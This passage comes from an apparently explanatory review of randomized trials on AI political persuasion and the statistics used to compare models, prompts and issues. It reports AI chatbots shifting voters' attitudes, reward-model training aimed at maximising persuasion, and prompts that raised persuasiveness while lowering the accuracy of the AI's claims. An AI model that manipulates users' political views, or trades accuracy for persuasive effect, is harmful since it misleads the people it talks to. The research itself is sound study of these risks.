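| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

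The human persuaders had good conditions. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours at £30 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The estimated increase in their effect from coaching was 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), so coaching may not have helped.

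The researchers also limited an AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters'. Its effect then differed from that of the coached debaters by 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). That interval rules out an advantage as large as the unrestricted AI's.

### Why the effects differ so much

The topic matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of people's starting opinions. Lin and colleagues found a gap almost eight times as large for the Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics as for the presidential election, but the ballot comparison left out people with strong views. In separate tests against a control group, an AI arguing for legalization moved 99 strong opponents by 14.8 points (6.0 to 23.7), and an AI arguing against it moved 209 strong supporters by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). Even people with firm views on psychedelics seem to have moved more than US voters did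 on Trump and Harris, whom they had already heard a great deal about.

Starting opinions limit how far a rating can move. The US ratings had a standard deviation of about 43 points, calculated from the published regression. The largest possible standard deviation on a 0–100 scale is 50, when half the people are at 0 and half at 100, so most participants must have been close to one end. About half of them talked to an AI that supported their own candidate and had little room to move further. The effect was larger among people who started out opposed to the AI's candidate. The Star reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris.

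Starting opinions can't explain the whole difference, because the AI in Argyle and colleagues' trials always argued against people's initial views and the effects were still only 2.5 to 4 points. Those trials also differed from the later UK ones in that they used an older model, had interactions of a few minutes at most, and covered immigration, on which many Americans have settled views. Without a trial that varies these features separately, it isn't possible to tell how much each contributes.

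The evidence on what the AI says is better because researchers have varied it at random. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between opposing arms fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In the UK trials, the limits on length and speed cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). The limits also changed other things about the conversations, so this result doesn't prove that the drop in claims alone reduced the effect.

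The choice of outcome questions can also make an effect look larger or smaller. In Massachusetts, the conversations about psychedelics produced a 22.7-point gap on the ballot measure, but a gap of 8.9 points (4.5 to 13.2) on drug legalization in general and only 2.6 (−0.8 to 6.1) on cannabis. The UK trials asked about the exact position the AI had defended. Argyle and colleagues instead averaged three questions, which for immigration covered border spending, the number of immigrants and visas sponsored by businesses. An argument that changed someone's mind about one of these may have had little effect on the average.

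Argyle and colleagues used a seven-point scale instead of a 0–100 scale, but this probably matters less because the coarser scale mainly adds noise. Neighbouring answers are about 17 points apart when converted to a 0–100 scale, so a person who moves by 3 points will usually give the same answer as before. But a few people near a boundary will move a whole step, and across a large sample these larger moves roughly make up for the small ones the scale misses.

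### Petitions and donations

Changing an attitude rating takes little effort, so large effects on ratings may not carry over to actions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured both. Participants who wanted to sign a petition had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only those who completed the process as signers. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, farm animals and child poverty.

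The first experiment had 8,000 participants. About a fifth had a neutral conversation, and the rest were split among 15 conditions that combined five AI models with three kinds of persuasive conversation. The AI gave facts about the petition's subject, gave facts about the organization behind it, or followed one of 200 randomly chosen persuasion prompts. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points on average. Participants also gave 4.9 percentage points more of their study bonus, or about 8 pence, to the organization. When they could switch the money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep it with the original one.

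The result for one further outcome was much less convincing. Participants could click a button up to 100 times to raise money, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked 2.3 times more. This difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

The second experiment, with 9,950 participants, compared eight persuasion strategies. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points on average, and the share of people who directed a small donation to the organization rose by 6.1 points. Given the sample sizes, the 95% interval for each experiment's average effect on signing extends no more than about 3 points either side, so chance can't explain either effect. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and prompts, and some of the petitions differed.

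Attitudes moved relatively little. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, whereas an effect of 13 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 27 would be about 0.48 standard deviations. The AI in these experiments was instructed to get signatures, and it could get them from people who already agreed with the petition without changing their opinion.

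The effect on donations was larger in the Save the Children experiment, where Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI specifically to raise money. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (16.6 to 26.0), while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

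The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-point difference between the two (11.3 to 18.1), because it depends on a control group of only 341 people. If the difference stayed the same, the AI would be a little over twice as effective if the canvassers' true effect were 11.6 points, and about eleven times as effective if it were 1.5 points.

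### Do effects on attitudes predict effects on actions?

Most trials measure only attitudes, but the AI that changes attitudes most may not be the one that changes behaviour most. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. They conclude that the two kinds of effect are uncorrelated and that studies of attitudes may generalize poorly to behaviour.

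The correlations are too imprecise to support such a strong conclusion. Thousands of people took part, but each correlation treats a whole condition as one observation. The standard 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05, which is based on 15 observations, and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.18, which is based on eight.

Noise in each condition's estimate also pulls the correlation towards zero. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by a factor for each measure:

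expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of attitude effects × reliability of signing effects)

Reliability here means the share of the variance in the estimated effects that comes from real differences between conditions. Each condition in the first experiment had about 427 people. If half of them sign, the standard error of the signing rate is 2.4 percentage points. Noise in the control group doesn't matter because it shifts every condition's estimate equally. Suppose the true signing effects vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 2 points. The real variance is 4 and the variance from chance is 5.9, so the reliability is 0.41. Even if attitude effects had no noise of their own and perfectly predicted the true signing effects, their expected correlation with the estimated signing effects would be √0.41, or 0.64.

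| True standard deviation of signing effects | Reliability | Expected correlation if the true one is 1 | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 2 points | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 4 points | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The first experiment would have been very unlikely to find a correlation if its 15 conditions had nearly equal effects on signing. Noise was a smaller problem in the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people per strategy. Its test for differences between strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with an average of about 7 expected by chance, so roughly a third of the variance between the estimated effects was noise. The second experiment's main weakness was that it compared only eight strategies.

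One source of error would instead push the correlation up. The same people provided both outcomes, so a condition that happened to get more persuadable participants would tend to show larger effects on both attitudes and signing. Together, the results make a nearly perfect relationship unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

Comparing prompts directly gives better evidence that effects on attitudes and actions can differ. In the first experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.20 standard deviations when the AI was prompted to give facts about the issue, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. The effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the same kind of prompt had the largest effect on attitudes but the smallest on signing, 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the other strategies. With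 1,000 people in one group and 7,000 in the other, that gap is about 2.4 standard errors. Choosing a prompt by its effect on attitudes can therefore mean choosing the wrong one for collecting signatures, though this evidence involves only one type of prompt.

A similar problem arises when researchers ask people how persuasive a message is instead of measuring whether it persuades them. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) points out that people can come to view a message more favourably without changing their attitude to the policy.

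### Whether small effects matter

Rand told Scientific American that the shift among US voters was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. In Nature's peer review file for the study, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a more sceptical referee warned that treating a shift of 2–3 points as a meaningful influence on elections could be an overreach, especially in prominent national races with many competing messages. Another referee noted that a move from 100 to 98 means little and asked about people who had switched sides. The results on vote choice partly answer this by showing that some people did.

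The disagreement is partly about arithmetic. The effect on an election is roughly the share of voters who talk to the AI, multiplied by the effect on those voters and the fraction of it that lasts until they vote. In the US trial, Harris's lead over Trump differed between the two arms by 5.3 percentage points (3.1 plus 2.2), so one AI accounts for about half of that, or 2.6 points. If a campaign got a tenth of all voters to have such a conversation on election day, its candidate's lead would grow by about 0.26 points. With the Canadian results, it would grow by about 0.9 points. Either could decide a very close election, but reaching a tenth of the electorate would take a huge effort.

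These effects shrink over time. According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third of the effect in the US trial remained a month later, which would cut the gain of 0.26 points to less than 0.1. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their UK policy trials, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). In the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

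This does not show that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion. The AI kept 14% of its original effect and the humans 5%, but the humans' interval is compatible with anything from none to about a quarter. The AI's effect was also larger at first, so it could shrink more before becoming undetectable.

Opposing campaigns can cancel each other out. If half of the voters talked to each side's AI, the average shift would be 0.3 points towards Poilievre in Canada and less than 0.1 points in Poland. Cancelling out requires both sides to reach the same number of people with equally persuasive systems. A campaign with better access to AI or to voters would keep some of its advantage.

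Getting people to talk to the AI may be the largest obstacle to AI influence. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to complete the first step. In their survey experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. They estimate that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They also conclude that traditional methods are currently much easier to scale.

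People can also become less willing to talk to an AI system if they distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who saw the stronger of two messages about the AI's political bias were 0.20 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.31) less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

This obstacle applies mainly to campaigns that have to attract an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that run these chatbots could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These companies wouldn't need to pay anyone to start a conversation, and they could reach the same person many times. The trials in this section don't show how large the effect would be, because researchers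 instructed the AIs to persuade, while an ordinary chatbot usually answers the user's question. Nearly all of the results also come from a single conversation on each issue.

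## Experiments that compare many models and prompts

Ranking chatbots by persuasiveness is harder than showing that one of them persuades people. Each may shift attitudes by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, but two chatbots often differ by only 1 to 3 points. The number of pairs to compare also grows faster than the number of models, from six pairs with four models to 171 with 19.

### How a factorial design reuses participants

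In a factorial design, researchers randomly assign each participant to one option for each of several factors, such as the model and the prompt. Suppose they have 2,000 people, two models and two prompts, so 500 people get each combination. To compare the models, they compare the 1,000 people who talked to one with the 1,000 who talked to the other, whichever prompt was in use. They compare the prompts using the same 2,000 people. Neither factor biases the comparison for the other, because each prompt is equally common with both models. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and the first rating has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one, both comparisons have a standard error of 0.8 points. Two separate trials with that precision would need 4,000 people.

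However, the estimated gap between the models is an average over the prompts in the trial. If the first model is better with one prompt and the second is better with the other, the average gap can be close to zero even when the gap for each prompt is large. To check for this, researchers estimate the interaction, which here is the gap between the models with one prompt minus the gap with the other. Each of these gaps rests on half as many people, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors, so the standard error doubles to 1.6 points. Detecting an interaction as large as the average gap therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average gap itself, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many.

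### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg and colleagues used factorial designs in all three of their *Levers* studies, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025. They randomized the prompt for each persuasive conversation. Depending on the study, they also randomized the model, its training and whether it had information about the participant. One of the eight prompts only told the AI to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven added a strategy, such as storytelling, relying on facts and evidence, or deep canvassing (drawing out people's own views before arguing). The first conversations in study 1 covered ten issues, and the remaining conversations drew on another 697.

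In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues counted 76,977 participants across three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), but many people took part more than once. The accepted version of the paper gives the number of different people as 42,357, based on their Prolific accounts, so the average person took part 1.8 times.

This changes little about the precision of the results. The repetition is between studies, so it doesn't affect comparisons within a study. Averages across studies are also little affected, because people were reassigned in each study and someone easily persuaded was as likely to land in one arm as in another. Even if everyone had stayed in the same arm throughout, an intraclass correlation of 0.3 would have made the standard errors only about 12% larger. The smaller number of distinct people matters more for whom the results describe. Many of the later participants had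 already argued with an AI for the same researchers, and a search for a rare kind of highly persuadable person would cover 42,357 people rather than 76,977.

In study 3, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.76 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.51, Grok-3 by 9.05 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.62. A direct test of the gap between the first two gave a p-value of 0.004, although their 95% intervals overlap (11.0 to 12.6 and 9.7 to 11.4). Readers often mistake such overlap for evidence that there is no real difference.

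Both effects are measured against the same control group, so its chance errors cancel out of the gap between them. Treating the two estimates as independent gives the gap a standard error of 0.61 points and a p-value of about 0.04. The published p-value implies a standard error of just over 0.4 points, so the study's minimum detectable gap between these two models was about 1.2 points, almost exactly the gap it found.

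Hackenburg and colleagues also asked whether larger models are more persuasive, measuring size by the computation used in a model's initial training. Across all models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13) for each tenfold increase in computation. The increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, and 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) among models that companies had trained for conversation in their own ways.

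Tens of thousands of people took part, but the last figure rests on ten estimates from seven models. Its interval includes both zero and the overall figure of 1.59. A direct comparison does suggest that the relationship is weaker for the companies' models than for the identically trained ones, by 1.39 points, though the interval barely excludes zero (0.11 to 2.72). Most of these companies don't publish how much computation they used, so the researchers relied on outside estimates, and random errors in those would also make the relationship look weaker.

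The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive across all conditions in study 3. This gap is solid evidence that later training can matter a great deal. The researchers contrast it with the 3.19 points that their fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, but this comparison is only a rough guide because the prediction extends the line far beyond any model they tested.

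The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. The first, further training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from study 1, had no clear effect on two open Llama models (0.26 points, p = 0.23). The second, reward modelling, used another model to predict how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would move the participant, and sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. This made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive.

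Reward modelling had a smaller estimated effect on the companies' own models, at −0.08 points in study 2 (p = 0.86) and 0.80 in study 3 (p < 0.001). These two results are compatible. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.5 for study 2, so its interval runs from roughly −1.0 to 0.9 and includes the study 3 estimate. If the true effect was 0.80, study 2 had about a 40% chance of detecting it. The difference between the two estimates is not significant (p is about 0.10). Averaging them, weighted by precision, gives 0.63 points, which is probably a better estimate than either alone, although study 3 used different models and chose from 20 candidate replies instead of 12.

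**Prompts.** Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points (1.84 to 2.75) to the effect of the basic prompt. The next-best strategy added 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81), while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Prompts that led the AI to make more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 (0.09 to 0.99). That interval is so wide because the correlation, as in the petition experiments, compares a few conditions rather than thousands of people.

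The most persuasive combinations were also less accurate. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 with other prompts, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

A month after study 1, the researchers questioned people again. The effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 for the first conversation and from 9.0 to 3.8 for the second, so 36% and 42% remained. Rough intervals for these shares overlap (24% to 48% and 32% to 52%), so there is no reason to think that the effect of the second conversation lasted better.

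People who only read a 200-word message from the AI moved 6.1 points at first, less than those who had a conversation with it, but 3.0 points of that shift remained a month later. By then, the conversation's advantage had shrunk by 2.8 points (0.5 to 5.2) and was nearly gone. These figures come from one model and only from people who returned for the follow-up, but they suggest that an immediate gap between two ways of persuading may not last.

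### Seven newer models on two issues

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested more recent models on far fewer issues. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le had 12,988 people watch a video or talk to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The chatbots argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges or against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In November, they ran a second study of 6,157 people with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, in which the chatbots argued against the view each participant had stated beforehand. The effects below are percentage-point differences in the share of people who took the AI's side, compared with a group that watched a placebo video.

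In the first study, the chatbots' average effect on tuition was 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advocate's video with a blank page. The researchers instead took an estimate of 9.7 from an earlier study and reweighted it to match the new sample, which reduced it to 5.9. Reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise, but here the standard error fell from 1.6 to 0.8, which is a reason to rely more on the tuition result.

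The second study gives the clearest ranking on the minimum wage. The effects were 16.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4, each with a standard error of 1.4. Every model clearly persuaded people. Whether the ranking is reliable depends on the differences between models, which have to be calculated from the published effects.

The models share a placebo group, which makes the gap between two models' effects easier to estimate. About 630 people talked to each model about the minimum wage, and the placebo group for that issue seems to have been about the same size. If so, half of the variance in each effect comes from the placebo group and cancels out of the gap. The gap then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, the same as a single effect, and the minimum detectable gap is about 3.9 points. If the estimates were independent, the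 standard error would be 1.4 × √2, or 2.0 points, and the minimum detectable gap would be 5.5.

| Gap on the minimum wage | Percentage points | p-value, shared placebo group | p-value if wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | 6.0 | < 0.001 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 3.8 | 0.007 | 0.055 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 3.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 and Grok 4 | 2.9 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
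| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 2.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Before any correction for testing six gaps, the data distinguish Grok 4 from the other models, and perhaps Claude from Gemini. They don't show that Claude is more persuasive than GPT-5. If the true gap between them is 2.2 points, a study this size had about a 35% chance of detecting it, and 80% power would require roughly 2,000 people per model. Detecting the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini with the same power would require about 12,000 per model.

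The order at the top also depends on how answers are scored. Chen, Kalla and Le asked people to rate their agreement on a five-point scale, then counted how many were on the AI's side. On the full scale, the effects on the minimum wage were 0.63 steps for GPT-5, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.57 for Claude and 0.45 for Grok, so Claude drops from first to third. But Grok came last for both positions on both issues with either scoring method. If the four models were equally persuasive, the chance that the same one would come last in all four groups is 1 in 64.

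### Issues are a sample too

A claim that one model is more persuasive than another is usually meant to apply to politics in general, or at least to more issues than tuition and the minimum wage. The issues in a trial are therefore a sample, like the participants, and the number of issues limits how well the trial can support such a claim.

The second study combined four pairs of an issue and a side. The next table gives the effects in percentage points.

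| What the AI argued | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 | Claude minus Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against in-state tuition | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| For in-state tuition | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 | 12.3 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| For a $15 minimum wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 6.8 |

Claude's effect ranges from 7 to 31 points. A fixed-effect average treats these as four measurements of one true effect and would give Claude's average a standard error of about 1.1 points. A random-effects average instead treats the four true effects as draws from a wider population. Chen, Kalla and Le used this method, and it gave Claude an average of 18.7 points with a standard error of 5.1. If the pairs get roughly equal weight, the standard error is:

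standard error = √((τ² + s²) / k)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across pairs, s is the typical standard error within a pair and k is the number of pairs. For Claude, τ is about 10 points and s is about 2.6. Recruiting more people reduces s but not τ, so even with an unlimited number of participants, the standard error would still be 10/√4, or 5 points.

The next table shows the effect of adding more issues if τ stayed at 10 points. The middle column spreads Claude's roughly 1,200 participants over more pairs, and the last column has ten times as many participants.

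| Pairs of issue and side | Standard error, same number of people | Standard error, ten times as many people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 700 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Increasing the number of pairs from four to ten with the same people helps far more than recruiting ten times as many people for the original four. This is a strong argument for spreading most of the *Levers* conversations across 697 issues, even though each issue had few participants.

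Even the standard error of 5.1 may be too small. Four numbers give only a rough estimate of τ, and an interval that allows for this would run from about 3 to 35 points, compared with the published 8.7 to 28.6. The four pairs also aren't a random sample. They come from two issues, and the people who heard arguments for a policy were its opponents, while those who heard arguments against it were its supporters, so some of the variation may come from differences between these groups. Using hundreds of issues doesn't fully solve the sampling problem, because there is no complete list of political issues to draw from. Hackenburg and colleagues took theirs from topics used by the polling company YouGov and from lists generated by GPT-4o.

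Ranking models doesn't require a precise average for each one. Most of the uncertainty in the averages for Claude and Grok comes from differences between issues that affected both models. All four models were most persuasive when arguing for in-state tuition and least persuasive when arguing against it. Taking the difference between Claude and Grok within each pair removes this shared variation. The four differences, shown in the last column of the table of effects, average 6.8 points with a standard error of 2.1. Treating the random-effects averages for Claude (18.7, standard error 5.1) and Grok (11.8, standard error 3.0) as independent would instead give a gap of 6.9 points with a standard error of 5.9, which is too large to distinguish the two models.

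This leaves the interaction between model and issue, which is how much one model's lead varies between issues. Claude's lead over Grok varied from 2 to 12 points, but Claude's effect was always between 1.4 and 1.7 times Grok's, so the two may differ by a fairly constant ratio. Claude's lead over GPT-5 was less consistent. GPT-5 did better when arguing against tuition and Claude did better on the other three pairs, so Claude's average lead of 2.9 points has a standard error of 2.2 points.

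### Does asking for facts make an AI more persuasive?

Chen, Kalla and Le gave half of their chatbots the information prompt that had worked best in *Levers* and the other half a plain instruction to persuade. They found no overall advantage for the information prompt. In the second study, its effect was 14.0 percentage points on the minimum wage and 15.8 on tuition, compared with 13.7 and 18.4 for the plain prompt.

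Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. On the full five-point scale, the information prompt was slightly ahead on both issues in both studies. Its average advantage is about 1 point when converted to a 0–100 scale, with an interval from roughly 0 to 2. That is smaller than the 2.29 points in *Levers*, but in the same direction.

The disagreement about GPT models is harder to dismiss. The next table averages over issues, and in the second study also over sides.

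| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

Comparing the prompts within each pair again gives clearer evidence than comparing GPT-5's two averages, which differ by 9.4 points and have standard errors of 4.0 and 2.9. The information prompt lowered GPT-5's effect in all four pairs, by 2.6, 6.8, 8.2 and 22.0 points, and it lowered GPT-4.1's effect on both issues. Chance is unlikely to explain that pattern, but the size of the drop on other issues is unknown. The evidence that the prompt raises Claude's effect is weaker, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 6.1 and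 8.9 points on the minimum wage but lost 1.3 and 1.6 on tuition.

The ranking of models therefore depends on the prompt. GPT-5 had the largest average effect with the plain prompt, and Claude had the largest with the information prompt. Claude comes first overall because the trial gave each prompt to half of the chatbots. A campaign would presumably use whichever prompt worked better for its model, and each of these two models had an effect of about 20 points with its better prompt.

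Chen, Kalla and Le offer two explanations for the conflict with earlier research, but stress that they can only speculate. One is that they tested different models. The other is that Lin and colleagues had forbidden their AI to use facts, which may have made it a worse conversation partner in general, so the loss of persuasiveness doesn't prove that facts persuade. This criticism of the earlier experiment is fair, but it can't explain the conflict with *Levers*, where the researchers added the same instruction as Chen, Kalla and Le did.

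The first explanation fits better, but it can't apply to all GPT models. In *Levers*, the information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o significantly more than it helped the older GPT-4o. Either GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ from those two models in how they respond to the prompt, or the prompt works differently on the two American issues. Many people have already heard the main facts about the minimum wage, but fewer may have heard those about a typical issue among the several hundred in *Levers*. A trial that ran GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 side by side on a wide range of issues could separate these possibilities.

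Chen, Kalla and Le also looked for an explanation in the conversations by having GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of them from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people moved on the five-point scale. Urging people to act, for instance by calling their representative, had the strongest positive association, with each extra rating point corresponding to 0.38 more steps of movement. GPT-5 urged action most under the plain prompt, where its average rating was 1.8, and less under the information prompt, where it was 1.2. If the association were causal, that drop would account for almost all of GPT-5's lost persuasiveness.

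There are good reasons to doubt that the link between calls to action and persuasion is causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once someone has started to agree with it, so persuasion may lead to the call to action rather than the reverse. GPT-5 also became less argumentative with the information prompt. Argumentative conversations moved people less, so by the same reasoning this change should have made it more persuasive. The researchers say that only randomly assigning the strategies could show whether they cause persuasion.

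### How long a ranking lasts

Companies replace their models faster than researchers can publish comparisons of them. When Chen, Kalla and Le ran their second study three months after the first, they replaced three of the four models. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, later that month, and the paper appeared the following March. A ranking of particular products is therefore mostly out of date by the time it is published.

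The findings about what makes a model persuasive could last longer, but the conflicting results for the information prompt are a reason not to assume so. The prompt gave the best results of eight strategies in spring 2025, but made GPT-4.1 less persuasive that August.

Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by including an older model in each new trial. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was tested in all three *Levers* studies, with effects of 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 points. These similar effects suggest that the participants and procedures hardly changed between studies, so differences between models tested months apart are probably real. GPT-4.5 was tested in two of the studies, with effects of 11.4 and 10.5 points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

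Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general ability have made AI substantially more persuasive, but their studies are less well suited to showing this. Both studies included Grok 4, but the chatbots tried to persuade a different group of people in the second. Neither study included any of the older models that had done no better than campaign advertisements in earlier research. Their results also can't be compared with those from *Levers*, because their figure of 14.5 for GPT-5 on the minimum wage is a change in the share of people, while the 10.5 for GPT-4.5 in *Levers* is a change in the average rating.

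## Many tests in one study, and preregistration

A trial that gives each of four models two prompts has eight combinations, or 28 pairs to compare. If all eight are equally persuasive, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive at the usual threshold. Across 28 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%.

The real chance is lower because all 28 comparisons come from the same eight averages. If one combination happens to get unusually persuadable participants, its gaps with the other seven all grow, so false positives tend to come in clusters. With equal numbers of people in each combination, the chance of at least one false positive is about 51%. The expected number is 1.4 whether or not the comparisons are independent.

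### Three ways to correct for many tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Bonferroni's method keeps it at 5% or less by dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

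The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

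The table applies the three methods to an invented list of five p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

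Holm never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is that it makes sample sizes and confidence intervals easy to calculate. Benjamini–Hochberg gives the most significant results, but it allows some of them to be false positives.

The choice of method doesn't always matter. In the second study of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, four of the six gaps between models on the minimum wage had approximate p-values below 0.05. Under each of the three methods, only the leads of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 over Grok 4 remain significant. Gemini 3's lead over Grok and Claude's lead over Gemini are no longer significant. A correction applied to one issue also leaves out the results on the other, where Grok also came last.

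Correcting for many tests lowers power unless the sample grows. With 28 tests, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0018, so an estimate must lie at least 3.12 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. To keep 80% power, the sample must grow by a factor of ((3.12 + 0.84) / (1.96 + 0.84))², or 2.0. A trial that needed 566 people per combination to detect a 3-point gap now needs about 1,130, or 9,070 in total. Without more people, its power falls from 80% to 37%.

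Making fewer comparisons often reduces the number of people a study needs. If the researchers only want to compare the models, they can average over the two prompts and test six gaps instead of 28. Each average then includes the people from two combinations. Even after a Bonferroni correction for six tests, about 440 people per combination are enough to detect a 3-point gap between models.

### Shrinking the estimates instead

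Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg leave the estimates alone and demand stronger evidence before calling them significant. A hierarchical model changes the estimates themselves. It treats the true effects of the conditions as draws from a common distribution, uses the data to estimate how widely they vary, and pulls each estimate towards the mean. This is called shrinkage. When all the conditions have similar standard errors, it works roughly like this:

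adjusted effect = mean + reliability × (estimated effect − mean)

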